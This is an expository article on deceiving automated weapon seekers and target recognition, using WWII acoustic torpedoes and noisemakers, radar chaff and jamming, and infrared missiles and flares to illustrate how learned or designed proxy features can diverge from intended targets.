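# Military deception against automated targeting, and what it shows about learned objectives

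## How a machine selects a target, and the two ways to deceive it

Military deception means misleading an opponent so that the opponent acts to the deceiver's advantage. For most of history the opponent was a person, such as a general reading reports or a lookout on a ship. Since the Second World War, armed forces have also had to deceive machines, because torpedoes, missiles, mines and surveillance systems pick out many targets from sensor readings alone. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes deception as aimed at the human mind, the machines that people rely on, or both.

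Machines can be deceived because they respond to something a sensor can measure, such as heat, sound or a radar echo, that usually accompanies an enemy ship or an armed drone, and not to the ship or drone itself. An opponent who knows what the sensor measures can produce that feature without the target, or remove it from the target. Systems built with machine learning still have this weakness, with the added difficulty that their engineers may not know which features they respond to.

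*Target profiles* (2019), written by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, sorts weapons by what their user specifies. A gunner chooses a place and a time, while the user of a naval mine or a missile-defence system chooses a kind of target. The mine or system then applies force wherever and whenever its sensor readings match a stored description of that kind. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), similarly defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon need not contain any artificial intelligence.

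The *target class* is the set of things the designer or commander wants the system to pick out. A *proxy feature* is a measurable property the system responds to because it usually accompanies the target class.

### From signal to action

A pressure-activated landmine is the simplest case of target selection. The sensor is a plate, the proxy feature is weight, and the action is an explosion. In Article 36's example, the threshold for an anti-personnel mine is 10 kilograms, so any animal or vehicle heavy enough sets it off as readily as a soldier does. Raising the threshold to 150 kilograms makes it an anti-vehicle mine.

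Most systems measure more than one thing. Automatic target recognition (ATR) software detects or classifies military targets in sensor data. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines echoes collected along a flight path into a detailed picture of the ground. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) traces the classical form of ATR for radar images to a 1993 design from Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

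Suppose a missile launcher stands in a field. Its metal surfaces return strong echoes, which appear in the picture as a patch of bright pixels. The software gives each pixel a score, (*x* − *m*)/*s*, where *x* is the pixel's brightness, *m* is the average brightness of the ground around it and *s* is the usual spread of that ground's brightness. Where the score exceeds a threshold, the software marks a candidate. It then measures features that engineers chose in advance, including the size, texture and contrast of the patch, and discards candidates that look more like trees or buildings. Finally, it compares the remaining candidates with stored patterns of known vehicles. *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (Novak, Owirka and colleagues, 1997) describes a later version that sends its reports to human image analysts. In a weapon, the same process ends in steering or detonation.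 The sensor and processing that find and follow the target are called the weapon's *seeker*.

Somebody has to set the threshold. A low threshold produces more *false positives*, in which the machine accepts something outside the target class, and a high one produces more *false negatives*, in which it fails to accept something inside the class. In *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993) tested the Lincoln design on 339 targets and five square kilometres of *clutter*, which is everything in view that is not the target. They had to set the first threshold low to catch most of the targets, which let in many false positives. The later stages cut the density of false positives by a factor of 100.

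### The same decision in a trained network

A neural network follows the same path from signal to action, but nobody chooses its features by hand. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) describes such a network as two functions in sequence. The first turns the image into features, and the second turns the features into a decision. The features often have no clear interpretation. As before, the network outputs a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and a threshold converts it into "target" or "not a target".

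The features come from training. Moore, Hurt and Malof (2026), in *Improved Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Sonar Imagery*, describe this process for networks that detect objects on the seabed. The developers start with sonar images correctly labeled as target or non-target. They feed an image to the network and compare its output with the label using a *loss*, a number that grows with the error. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. An algorithm then calculates how the loss would change with each of the network's *parameters*, its millions of adjustable numbers, and shifts each one slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Moore and colleagues repeated this over their whole training set forty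 times. The result is a rule that fits the examples but that no engineer wrote down.

### Two sets that only partly overlap

Call the target class *T*, and call the set of inputs that the system accepts *P*. A thing lies in *P* when the signal it produces at the sensor gets past the threshold, so the same launcher may lie in *P* from one angle and outside it from another. In a perfect system *T* and *P* would coincide. Article 36 draws them as two overlapping circles, under the names "intended targets" and "target profile", and calls the profile an approximation of intent. The four possible cases are these:

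| | Inside *P*: the system accepts it | Outside *P*: the system ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside *T*: a real target** | Correct detection | False negative, including the camouflaged target |
| **Outside *T*: anything else** | False positive, including the decoy | Correct rejection |

A *decoy* displays the proxy features but is not in the target class, so it lies in *P* but outside *T*. *Camouflage* removes or disguises the proxy features of a real target. If it works, the target lies in *T* but outside *P*. *Spoofing* sends or reflects a false signal that the sensor registers as real. Like a decoy, it adds a false target to *P*, but there may be no object where the target appears to be.

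Both kinds of error occur even when no enemy is trying to deceive the machine. A sheep can set off a landmine by accident, for example. A deceiver looks for cases where the targets a machine selects differ from those it is meant to select, and creates such cases on purpose. The ICRC lists spoofing and deceptive countermeasures among the reasons autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime.

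Changing the target profile *P* has limited benefit, because making targets harder to imitate also makes them easier to hide. A narrow profile, such as the sound of one particular ship, matches few other objects, but the machine will miss the ship if its sound changes. A broad profile, such as the heat of any vehicle engine, is harder to escape but easier to imitate.

### Showing the false and hiding the real

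Deception researchers made the same division long before anyone applied it to recognition software. The American scholar Barton Whaley built a classification of deceptions from cases in war and stage magic, with advice from counterespionage officers, poker players and football quarterbacks, among others. The National Research Council's *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) summarises his view that every deception combines dissimulation, which hides what is real, with simulation, which shows what is false. Whaley found three forms of each, which gave nine combinations. The Council noted that he had sorted every magic trick on a long list into these nine, but that nobody had yet checked whether independent judges would sort them the same way.

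The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone?* (1989), by the Marine officer John LeHockey, gives military examples of both kinds of deception. *Masking* hides a thing by making it blend into its surroundings, and *repackaging* hides it by making it look like something else, as when soldiers put a canvas truck over a tank. Either one moves a member of *T* out of *P*. *Inventing* shows the enemy something false by creating a new thing, such as a rubber tank, and *mimicking* does so by making one thing imitate another. In the Vietnam War, American F-4 fighters used electronic disguise to pass for slower F-105 bombers on a routine raid. North Vietnamese MiGs came up to attack the supposed bombers, and the F-4s shot down seven MiGs in twelve minutes. The F-4s were enemy aircraft, but they were not in *T*, because membership depends on what the commander is after, and the North Vietnamese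 commanders were after vulnerable bombers.

The remaining two forms fit the diagram less neatly. Whaley's *decoying* means diverting attention, for instance with a feint, which differs from using a decoy as defined above. *Dazzling* hides the real thing by confusing the observer with excess signals. The target may never leave *P*, but it becomes one of many things the machine accepts, and an operator who raises the threshold to reduce that number may lose the target too.

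Armies usually hide real targets and display false ones at the same time. In *Like Moths to a False Flame*, a US Army article on protecting headquarters, Dolan (2025) describes an opponent who finds a command post by its radio emissions, sends a drone to confirm the find and then calls in artillery. Dolan proposes a false command post that transmits and looks like a real one, while the real one cuts its emissions and changes its appearance. Since the opponent strikes only when both the radio receivers and the drone camera indicate a command post, a decoy that imitates the emissions but not the appearance may achieve little.

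Whaley's theory concerns misperception, however, and a seeker has no beliefs to mislead. American doctrine, as Ryan and Singer report it, holds that deception should be aimed at the enemy's decision maker, with the enemy's sensors serving as a channel for false information. When a weapon acts on its own sensor, there is no decision maker to persuade, so the deceiver needs only an input on the right side of a threshold rather than a believable story.

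### What decoys do to a detector that has not changed

*Precision* is the share of accepted items that belong to the target class. It depends heavily on things outside the detector, as an invented example shows. Suppose a detector examines images of the 10 launchers in an area and 1,000 images of empty ground, and accepts 95% of the launchers and 1% of the empty scenes. On average it accepts 9.5 launchers and 10 empty scenes, so its precision is 9.5 / 19.5, or about 49%. In the other rows of the table, only the enemy's behaviour changes, and the detector accepts decoys at the same 95% rate as launchers.

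| Situation | Launchers accepted | Other items accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deception | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |
| 10 decoys | 9.5 | 19.5 | 33% |
| 30 decoys | 9.5 | 38.5 | 20% |
| No decoys; camouflage halves detection of launchers | 4.75 | 10 | 32% |

A commander who fired ten missiles at randomly chosen accepted items would aim about five at launchers in the first case and two in the third. Ten decoys and the camouflage reduce precision by nearly the same amount, but with the camouflage the machine also misses about five launchers, compared with an average of half a launcher in the other cases.

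A stricter threshold reduces false alarms from clutter, but it does little against decoys that pass as often as launchers. Suppose it lowers acceptance to 80% for launchers and 0.1% for empty scenes. Without decoys, precision rises to 89%. With 30 decoys that also pass 80% of the time, precision is 24%. No threshold can raise it above 25% as long as decoys and launchers pass at equal rates, because only 10 of the 40 launcher-like objects are launchers. To exceed that limit, the detector needs another feature that the decoys lack.

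Deception does a different kind of damage when people review the results. *The Art of Deception Revisited*, which reviews eighteen studies for the Dutch military journal *Militaire Spectator*, distinguishes deception that makes the opponent certain of one wrong answer from deception that multiplies the possibilities, so that the opponent delays or spreads resources over all of them. Thirty decoys among ten launchers have the second effect even on an analyst who knows that most of the reports are false.

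The same arithmetic applies when the extra objects are civilian. Article 36 discusses a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines, used by a commander who means to attack armoured vehicles. The chance of hitting an armoured vehicle depends directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

Performance in the field is therefore hard to predict from test results. Moore and colleagues balanced their sonar training data to about 7 targets for every 30 non-targets, but the validation set they used to check for overfitting had 1 target for every 159 non-targets. The invented detector, which detects 95% of targets and falsely flags 1% of non-targets, would have a precision of about 96% on the first mixture and 37% on the second. In war, the opponent partly controls the mixture and can change it after the tests are over.

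### What "learned objective" means for a classifier

For a system that sorts inputs into targets and non-targets, the *learned objective* is the rule, defined by the parameters at the end of training, that maps each input to a decision. The term does not imply that the system wants or intends anything. The designer has an objective in the ordinary sense, which is for the system to pick out *T*. The labelled examples and the loss express that objective more or less well, and *P* is whatever the learned rule accepts.

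The training examples constrain the learned rule only for inputs that resemble them. Moore and colleagues trained fourteen networks, with between 22 million and 303 million parameters each, on images from two stretches of seabed and tested them on a third, using about 18,500 images from each location. Every network classified its training images almost perfectly. On the unfamiliar seabed, their average precision, a measure that combines precision over all possible thresholds, ranged from 57% to 90%. A near-perfect fit to the training data therefore did not determine what a network would accept elsewhere. The spread does not show that each network had learned a different feature, because the networks also differed in design.

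A network may even fit its examples through something other than the target, such as the ground around a vehicle. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) examines this possibility for radar images. A failure can come from a badly chosen feature, a badly learned one or a class that no sensor can observe, and the cause varies from case to case. In practice, the boundary of a learned rule is hard to inspect. Article 36 warns that with machine learning, the things that trigger a false positive may not resemble the target in any way a person could notice. A commander therefore cannot list in advance what the weapon will accept, the way anyone can list things that weigh more than 10 kilograms.

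## Homing torpedoes and radar in the Second World War

In September 1943 German submarines began to attack Atlantic convoys with the T5, a torpedo that steered itself towards the noise of a ship's propellers. The Allies called it the Gnat. The German navy wanted it mainly for sinking escorts, the warships that guarded merchant convoys. Escorts were small, fast and quick to turn, so they were hard to hit with ordinary torpedoes, but their speed also made them loud. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the T5's proxy feature was cavitation noise, the high-pitched sound of bubbles collapsing around propellers, at the pitch typical of an escort moving at 10 to 18 knots.

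### Steering by two hydrophones

A U-boat fired the T5 on a straight course to meet the ship, and homing began once the torpedo came close enough. Its nose held two hydrophones, or underwater microphones, one pointing to each side. According to *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, an American study written after Germany's surrender, the electronics compared the strength of the two signals and swung the rudder hard to the left when the left signal exceeded the right by 2 or 3 decibels. On the setting for attacks from ahead, the rudder stayed there until the right signal exceeded the left by a similar margin, so the torpedo wove from side to side as it closed on the source.

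The torpedo steered by comparing the loudness of the sound on its two sides. A rule based on a fixed level of loudness would not have worked, because the sound grows many times stronger as the torpedo approaches. The comparison gave only the direction of the dominant noise, so the torpedo steered the same way whether or not the noise came from a ship.

A captain could try to remove the proxy feature, the ship's noise, by slowing down. A torpedo could home on a ship moving at 7 knots from only about a fifth of the distance it could at 15 knots. But a slow ship was easier to hit with ordinary torpedoes. The Allies relied mostly on a decoy instead. Escorts towed a noisemaker about 180 metres behind them, with metal bars or pipes that clashed together as water flowed past.

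A short calculation shows why the torpedo steered towards the louder source. A noisemaker 12 decibels louder than the ship produces four times the sound pressure, and sound pressure falls roughly in inverse proportion to distance. The two sounds are therefore equally strong at a point 180 metres from the noisemaker and 45 metres from the propellers, and a torpedo farther from the ship than this receives more sound from the noisemaker. The American analysts also found that, as long as the noisemaker lay ahead of the torpedo, the ship could affect the steering only within about 45 metres of its propellers. A later American model was about 30 decibels louder than a small escort at the T5's frequencies, which by the same rule cuts the distance to about 6 metres.

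### From the first attack to the redesigned torpedo

The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, had been experimenting with its own acoustic torpedo since 1942. According to Navy Office, Melbourne's *South-West Pacific Anti-Submarine Report* (1944), a secret bulletin, the British designed the Foxer, a countermeasure to the German acoustic torpedo, three months before the first attacks. They knew little or nothing then about how the torpedo detected sound or steered, so they aimed to defeat most of the possible combinations of detection and steering methods. The Foxer consisted of two noisemakers towed side by side, each producing at least ten times as much sound as the ship.

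The Germans also rushed the T5. According to U-boat Command's daily record, published as U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log* (1943), the torpedo would normally have been ready in early 1944. The navy's commander-in-chief moved the date forward to October 1943 and then to August, which meant skipping the normal course of tests.

The acoustic torpedo hit its first ships on 20 September. The Royal Canadian Navy began experiments with a pipe noisemaker on 21 September and held sea trials on 22 September, as Legion Magazine's *GNATs versus CATs* recounts. Within days it was distributing 400 sets of Canadian Anti-acoustic Torpedo (CAT) gear. The British had equipped a complete escort group with Foxers within 17 days of the first casualty. The United States already had a single towed noisemaker in production, and its larger escorts were generally receiving an improved model by January 1944.

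Germany responded with the T11, a redesigned T5 that NavWeaps describes as less influenced by Foxer. The Allies had expected such attempts. American engineers had decided early on against noisemakers that produced separate bangs, such as a string of small explosive charges, because a torpedo that averaged the sound over time would still follow the ship's steadier noise. Averaging would have given the torpedo a second feature, steadiness, that some decoys lacked.

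### What the noisemakers cost

Towing a noisemaker made an escort less effective. The noise interfered with its sonar, which finds submarines by sound echoes, and gave U-boats early warning of its approach. The towline restricted its turns, and one of the main American models worked only between 12 and 19 knots. Crews also could not wait for a sonar contact before deploying the device, because in 7 of the 14 attacks on escorts up to May 1944, nobody suspected that a U-boat was there until it was within about 2.3 kilometres.

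Many crews decided that the protection was not worth the trouble. Some British escorts carried Foxers for a long time without using them, which Navy Office, Melbourne attributes to bad weather, faults in the running gear and the difficulty of holding a sonar contact. The Canadian device was easier to use, because one man could launch it and the crew could switch it on and off. American engineers also tested noisemakers that a crew could throw overboard and abandon, but a ship would have needed a new one every 90 seconds for as long as a torpedo might be coming. Without a detector to warn of torpedoes, this was practical only when the crew knew a submarine was close.

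### Testing the decoy

The noisemaker's position mattered as well as its loudness, because the T5's hydrophones faced forward. A torpedo that approached the noisemaker from behind and passed over it would then have the ship in front and the noisemaker at its back, where its hydrophones were least sensitive. The British therefore towed two noisemakers, so that a torpedo that had passed one would still have the other off to its side. American analysts drew the torpedo's likely paths by hand for different assumptions about its hydrophones, and concluded that one loud noisemaker would probably be enough.

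In June 1944 the US Navy captured the submarine U-505 with two T5s on board. Measurements showed that the torpedoes' hydrophones were 42 decibels less sensitive to sound from behind than to sound from the best direction, a larger difference than the analysts had assumed. Other things being equal, a noisemaker 30 decibels louder than the ship would therefore register 12 decibels weaker when it was directly behind the torpedo. By the inverse-distance rule, in the worst case the ship would register more strongly than the noisemaker once the torpedo was about 35 metres past the noisemaker.

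Trials that October were more reassuring. In 20 runs with the captured torpedoes, the louder American noisemaker gave good protection, and so did the older one except in one run when its output was erratic. The torpedoes swung so widely from side to side that they never passed directly over the noisemaker. The remaining danger was that a torpedo heading for the noisemaker would hit the ship on the way. One fired from 11 degrees off the bow did so, while three fired from about 20 degrees missed by at least 30 metres.

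Nobody could explain the wide swings until after the war. The clashing pipes produced sharp peaks of sound, and at high volume the electronics no longer responded to a difference of 2 or 3 decibels between the two sides. They needed a difference of more than 12 decibels, which the hydrophones could not supply from any direction. The rudder therefore stayed hard over until the noisemaker was far enough to one side for its signal to weaken. The decoy worked partly through a quirk of the torpedo's circuits that its designers had not known about. A second version of the T5 had a different amplifier, and *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo* leaves open whether it would have swung the same way.

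### Counting the hits

The evidence from combat is much weaker than the evidence from trials. By the end of the war in Europe, American analysts had attributed 51 torpedo hits to the T5:

| Situation of the ship | Anti-submarine ships | Merchant ships |
|---|---|---|
| Towing a noisemaker | 7 | 0 |
| Moving at under 9 knots | 3 | 1 |
| Probably no countermeasure | 22 | 18 |
| Total | 32 | 19 |

The table does not show whether noisemakers worked, because it leaves out how many T5s the Germans fired at ships with and without them. Of the 32 anti-submarine ships hit, 7 were towing a noisemaker. If 22% of the shots were at ships towing one, the device made no difference. If the share was 80%, the risk of a hit was about fourteen times lower with a noisemaker than without. The analysts warned against judging from such data, since they usually learned of a torpedo only if it hit, and they often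 could not be sure that it was an acoustic one.

Navy Office, Melbourne, was more confident. In 1944 it reported no casualty, with two possible exceptions, among ships that had followed the recommended tactics or had British Foxers "streamed and working". Because of the word "working", a failure could be blamed on the condition of the equipment rather than on the idea behind it. Of the seven ships towing noisemakers in the American table, two had a British single-noisemaker set in poor condition.

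German commanders reportedly told U-boat crews not to fire a T5 near a noisemaker unless they were almost directly behind the target. If the crews obeyed, the decoy prevented some shots as well as diverting others, and a count of hits and misses would not include the shots it prevented.

Using propeller noise as a proxy also had a disadvantage for the attacker that the table does not show. Torpedoes that followed the noise tended to hit the stern, where crews could often contain the damage. Of the T5s that hit anti-submarine ships, 63% struck the stern. Only 44% of T5 hits on these ships sank them, compared with 84% of hits by other torpedoes.

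German counts of sinkings were far less reliable. U-boat Command recorded 12 escorts and 9 merchant ships sunk in the first battle, around convoys ONS 18 and ON 202. The Allies had lost 3 escorts and 6 merchant ships, with another escort damaged. U-boat Command also logged 13 certain hits from 24 firings of the T5, 12 of them on escorts. Even if the T5 sank or damaged all four escorts, the true number of hits on escorts was a third of the number logged.

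The error probably came from the way U-boat crews learned the result of a shot. The T5 became dangerous so soon after launch that the submarine usually had to dive at once to avoid its own torpedo. The crew then listened for an explosion, but a premature explosion sounded much like a hit. U-boat Command expected some T5s to detonate by themselves, and Allied ships reported explosions in their wakes.

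The false count then distorted U-boat Command's later judgments. Command believed that it had sunk seven escorts on the first night, yet its submarines kept meeting more. The U-boat Archive log accepts the seven sinkings and attributes the remaining escorts to new groups brought in by the Allies. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the navy, took the reported sinkings as a sign that attacks on convoys were feasible again, according to Family Heritage's *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs*. Command had used explosions as a proxy for sunken ships, and American forces later overcounted the trucks they had destroyed on the Ho Chi Minh Trail in a similar way.

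### Metal strips that look like aircraft

Two months before the T5 appeared, British bombers used a decoy against radar. A radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and times the echo. If the echo returns after a time *t*, the object is at a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light, so a delay of 200 microseconds means 30 kilometres. Early operators judged whether an echo came from an aircraft by its position, strength and movement.

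A thin metal strip can return a surprisingly strong radar echo. The radio wave drives electric charge back and forth along the strip. If the strip is the right length for the wavelength, the charge reaches the far end just as the wave reverses, so each push adds to the one before, like pushing a swing in time with its motion. A large current builds up and sends out radio waves of its own. A strip of the wrong length responds much more weakly, so whoever cuts the strips has to know the radar's wavelength.

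One strip still returns only a weak echo, but a radar cannot separate objects that are very close together. It adds up the echoes from everything inside a volume called its *resolution cell*, so a cloud of strips within one cell can produce an echo as strong as a bomber's.

The Royal Air Force first dropped such strips, now called chaff, in combat over Hamburg in July 1943, under the code name Window. In Whaley's terms this was mostly dazzling, since the bombers still produced their own echoes. Nalty, in *Electronic Countermeasures in the Air War Against North Vietnam*, treats the British night raids as the first systematic use of electronic countermeasures, which also included disrupting the radio links between German pilots and their ground controllers.

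### Filtering by speed

Chaff produces an echo like an aircraft's but moves differently. The strips are so light that the air slows them almost at once, and they then drift with the wind. A radar can measure this difference through the Doppler effect, which raises the frequency of the echo from an approaching object by 2*v*/λ, where *v* is the speed of approach and λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, an aircraft approaching at 100 metres per second shifts the frequency by 2,000 hertz, while strips drifting towards the radar at 10 metres per second shift it by 200. A filter that discards small shifts removes most of the echoes from the strips, along with those from the ground.

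Because *v* measures only movement towards or away from the radar, an aircraft flying across the beam has almost no speed of approach, however fast it is going, and the filter discards it too. Pilots learned to exploit this. Paul Kennard, a former electronic-warfare instructor in the Royal Air Force, explains in European Security & Defence that a pilot can disappear from older Doppler radars by turning side-on. Helicopters are slow enough to do this without turning fully side-on. Although the filter helped radars reject decoys, it also gave pilots a way to hide. Kennard adds that newer, electronically steered radars are less susceptible.

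### Leading a tracker away

A radar that guides a weapon has to follow one echo automatically. The usual method resembles the T5's steering but uses time instead of direction. The tracker processes only signals that arrive in a short interval, called the *range gate*, around the predicted time of the next echo. It splits the gate into an early half and a late half and shifts it toward whichever half receives more energy, so the gate moves later as the target moves away and earlier as it approaches.

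Chaff can disrupt this process if the pilot releases it and then turns out of the resolution cell, so that the tracker follows the cloud instead of the aircraft. A *repeater jammer*, a later device, gives the deceiver more control by receiving the radar's pulse and sending back a copy.

At first the copy arrives together with the real echo, so the gate stays centered on both. The jammer then strengthens the copy until it supplies most of the energy in the gate. Next, the jammer delays each copy slightly more than the last. The late half of the gate now receives more energy than the early half, and the tracker moves the gate to follow. The real echo eventually falls outside the gate and no longer affects the tracker. When the jammer stops transmitting, the gate is empty and the tracker has to search for the aircraft again.

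Both devices, like flares against heat-seeking missiles, rely on the sensor following the stronger of two signals. Unlike chaff, the repeater can also imitate an aircraft's speed, because it transmits a copy of the radar's own signal and can shift the frequency. Modern versions record the pulse digitally before replaying it, and some fly on drones or fall from the aircraft as expendable decoys.

Defenders can track a feature of the echo that is harder for a jammer to copy. A simple repeater cannot retransmit a pulse before receiving it, so its copy always lags slightly behind the real echo, and a tracker that follows the front edge of the echo is harder to lead away from the target. Defenders can also use a different sensor. From 1968 the North Vietnamese added optical sights to the radars that guided their anti-aircraft missiles. Nalty notes that the sights were immune to jamming but needed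 good visibility.

### Knowing which feature to imitate

The engineers who built these systems had chosen the proxy features themselves and knew some of the risks. The designers of the T5 knew that the U-boat firing it also made noise and could satisfy the homing rule without being an intended target, so they kept the hydrophones from steering the torpedo for the first 500 metres.

The deceiver had to work out from the outside which feature the designers had chosen for the weapon to follow. Knowing the general kind of feature was enough for a first attempt. The British designed the Foxer knowing little more than that the torpedo would follow sound. How reliable the decoy would be depended on finer details, such as how well the torpedo's hydrophones picked up sound from behind.

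The German navy tried to hide its U-boats from Allied aircraft but guessed wrongly which feature the aircraft were detecting. From early 1943 the aircraft hunted U-boats with radar at a wavelength of 10 centimetres, and the U-boats' warning receivers could not detect wavelengths below 60 centimetres. *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history by OP-20-G, the US Navy's codebreaking section, describes how the Germans tried to work out how the aircraft were finding the boats. Crews had reported a dull red glow from attacking aircraft, and German technical staff suspected that the Allies were detecting infra-red radiation. They covered U-boats with a special paint meant to absorb it. Later they blamed radio emissions from the warning receivers and banned the sets. By September they had learned about the 10-centimetre radar, after spending the summer trying to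 hide U-boats from infra-red detection that the aircraft were not using.

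## Heat-seeking missiles and flares

The German navy suspected infrared detection fifteen years before it became a serious danger to aircraft. On 24 September 1958, Nationalist Chinese pilots from Taiwan fired the American-made Sidewinder, the first heat-seeking anti-aircraft missile, in combat for the first time. They shot down at least four Communist MiG-17 fighters, according to *Freedoms Flying Snake*, an article from Marine Corps University.

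Unlike a radar, a heat-seeking missile transmits no signal that could warn an aircraft it is being tracked. White's US Navy textbook, *Aircraft Infrared Principles, Signatures, Threats, and Countermeasures* (2012), explains that a pilot's first warning may be the flash of the launch, with a few seconds left to respond. The usual response is to release flares, decoys that burn brightly in the infrared. Missile designers reacted by making seekers check more properties before accepting a target, and flare designers then imitated those properties. The evidence only partly supports the idea that deception gets harder with every property a seeker checks.

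### Following the centre of the heat

Warm objects give off infrared radiation, and the visible hot parts of a jet engine, at roughly 450 to 650 °C, give off a lot. In an early seeker, a telescope focused this radiation through a spinning disc onto a single detector. Half the disc carried alternating clear and opaque spokes. A small hot spot produced a flickering signal as the spokes passed across it, and the timing of the flicker within each rotation of the disc gave the spot's direction from the centre of the view. The seeker then turned its telescope to centre the spot. A sunlit cloud covered several spokes at once and flickered much less, so the electronics could filter out most of its signal.

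The proxy feature was therefore heat from a small source, and a flare is also small and hot. With both a flare and an aircraft in view, the seeker followed their average position, weighted by brightness. If the flare was four times as bright, the seeker pointed four-fifths of the way from the aircraft to the flare. As the two moved apart, the aircraft drifted out of the seeker's view. Most heat-seeking missiles cannot search for a target again after launch, so the aircraft was then safe.

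To draw a missile away, a flare has to outshine the engine while both are in the seeker's view, and keep burning until the aircraft has left that view. It also has to fit into a small dispenser, so it makes up for its size by burning hotter. As a result, a flare is much hotter than an aircraft, lights up suddenly, slows and falls once released, and looks like a point or a streak. Later seekers used all of these differences to distinguish flares from aircraft.

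### Sudden brightness and unusual motion

A flare's brightness jumps within a fraction of a second, while an aircraft's normally grows steadily as the missile approaches. A seeker can measure how fast the signal is rising and react when the rate passes a threshold. Jackman's doctoral thesis, *Pre-emptive Infrared Countermeasures* (Cranfield University, 2011), describes two possible reactions. The seeker can stop tracking for a moment while the missile continues its current turn, or it can shift its view in the aircraft's direction of travel. In both cases, the flare should have fallen out of view by the time tracking resumes.

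A seeker can use a sudden increase in brightness to trigger further checks for a flare, but White considers it too weak a clue to identify one without other evidence. Flare designers can respond with a flare that brightens slowly. White considers this type not reliable enough to use alone and recommends combining it with others.

Motion can also trigger the reaction. When a seeker starts to follow a flare that is dropping behind, its line of sight swings faster than it did while following the aircraft. Designers have responded with flares shaped to lose speed more slowly and flares with small rocket motors that fly along with the aircraft for a while. Even an ordinary flare may get past a motion check if the seeker is directly ahead of or behind the aircraft, because from there the flare appears to separate from the aircraft slowly.

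### Comparing two wavelength bands

A hotter object gives off more radiation at every wavelength, but the increase is greatest at short wavelengths. Planck's law gives the amount. For an ideal emitter at temperature *T*, the radiation from each unit of surface at wavelength λ is

*L* = (*a*/λ⁵) / (e^(*b*/λ*T*) − 1)

where *a* and *b* are constants. With wavelengths in micrometres and temperatures in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273), *b* is about 14,388.

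Suppose a seeker measures radiation at 2 and at 4 micrometres. Dividing the first amount by the second removes *a* and leaves 32 / (e^(3,597/*T*) + 1). For engine metal at 800 kelvins, the ratio is 32 / 90.7, or about 0.35. According to Jackman, an ordinary flare burns at around 2,000 kelvins, which gives a ratio of 32 / 7.04, or about 4.5. A seeker that rejects everything with a ratio above 1 would accept the engine and reject the flare.

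Size and distance change both measurements by the same factor, so they don't affect the ratio, apart from absorption by the air. Making a flare larger therefore wouldn't help it pass the test. A flare at the engine's temperature of 800 kelvins would pass, but it would need about 18 times the area to be as bright at 4 micrometres as a flare at 2,000 kelvins.

*New counter-countermeasure algorithm for two-color infrared seekers* (Oh, Doo and colleagues, 2000) describes an algorithm that uses the ratio between two infrared bands to identify the flare's share of a mixed signal and remove it. It worked well in simulations. Other seekers compare infrared with ultraviolet, which ordinary flares emit but aircraft engines hardly do.

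Flare designers responded with *spectral flares*, which emit in the different bands in proportions closer to an aircraft's. White notes that better-matched materials are typically less bright, and that their output changes with altitude and airspeed. Spectral flares suit aircraft that give off little heat.

### Comparing the checks in simulation

Jackman simulated missile attacks on a fast jet flying straight and level at an altitude of one kilometre. The missile started from 10 distances in each of 24 directions, for a total of 240 engagements per case, and counted as a hit if it passed within two metres of the jet. The jet released two flares shortly after the missile came within detection range. The simulations covered two seeker designs, the later of which tracked more accurately and could detect cooler parts of the aircraft. The table gives the share of engagements in which the jet escaped.

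| Situation | Earlier seeker | Later seeker |
|---|---|---|
| No flares, no check | 19% | 11% |
| Flares, no check | 100% | 100% |
| Flares, motion trigger | 88% | 71% |
| Flares, sudden-brightness trigger | 53% | 47% |
| Flares, two-band check | 38% | 34% |
| No flares, two-band check | 23% | 20% |

Flares raised the jet's chance of escape by 81 and 89 percentage points against seekers with no check, but by only 15 and 14 points against the two-band seekers. The brightness trigger worked better than the motion trigger because a flare produced a clearer spike in brightness than in the seeker's rate of turn.

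A simulation can repeat the same attack with only one thing changed, so differences between the rows show the check's effect within the model. The percentages are not odds of survival in combat, because they count all 240 starting positions equally and real attackers would favour some. Jackman built the models from published data, left sensor noise and the atmosphere out of most runs, and thought a real two-band seeker would probably work differently. Chemring Countermeasures, a flare manufacturer, funded the thesis and wrote the simulation software.

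Physical tests do not reproduce the missile's approach to its target. Engineers can point a real seeker at a real aircraft releasing flares, but the seeker stays mounted on a vehicle or under another aircraft. White therefore considers both simulation and physical tests necessary, and warns that a simulation is only as good as its validation against measurements.

### How a check can lose the aircraft

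Real aircraft must also pass every test that designers add to screen out flares. If a seeker applies four independent tests and 95% of aircraft pass each one, it will accept only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of aircraft.

Jackman's table shows a small loss of this kind. With no flares in the air, the two-band seekers missed the jet more often than the plain ones. For a four-engined transport aircraft, the two-band check raised the chance of escaping the later seeker from 5% to 9%, but lowered the chance of escaping the earlier one from 27% to 17%. Jackman suggests that the earlier seeker without the check tracked poorly when it had four separate hot engines in view.

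Pushing the seeker's view too far forward can lose the aircraft as well as the flare. The right distance depends on how fast the aircraft is crossing the view, which the seeker may not be able to measure. In Jackman's simulations, a push large enough to lose the flare in some engagements would have lost the aircraft in others, so the designer had to compromise.

A deceiver can also cause such losses deliberately. In *Modelling Fast Jet Infrared Countermeasures*, Glover, Richardson and Barlow (2020) simulated a seeker that rejected anything emitting both infrared and ultraviolet. They ran 924 engagements for each case. Without flares, the jet escaped in 30% of them. They expected a flare to make little difference, because the seeker was designed to reject ordinary flares, but releasing one raised the escape rate to 50%.

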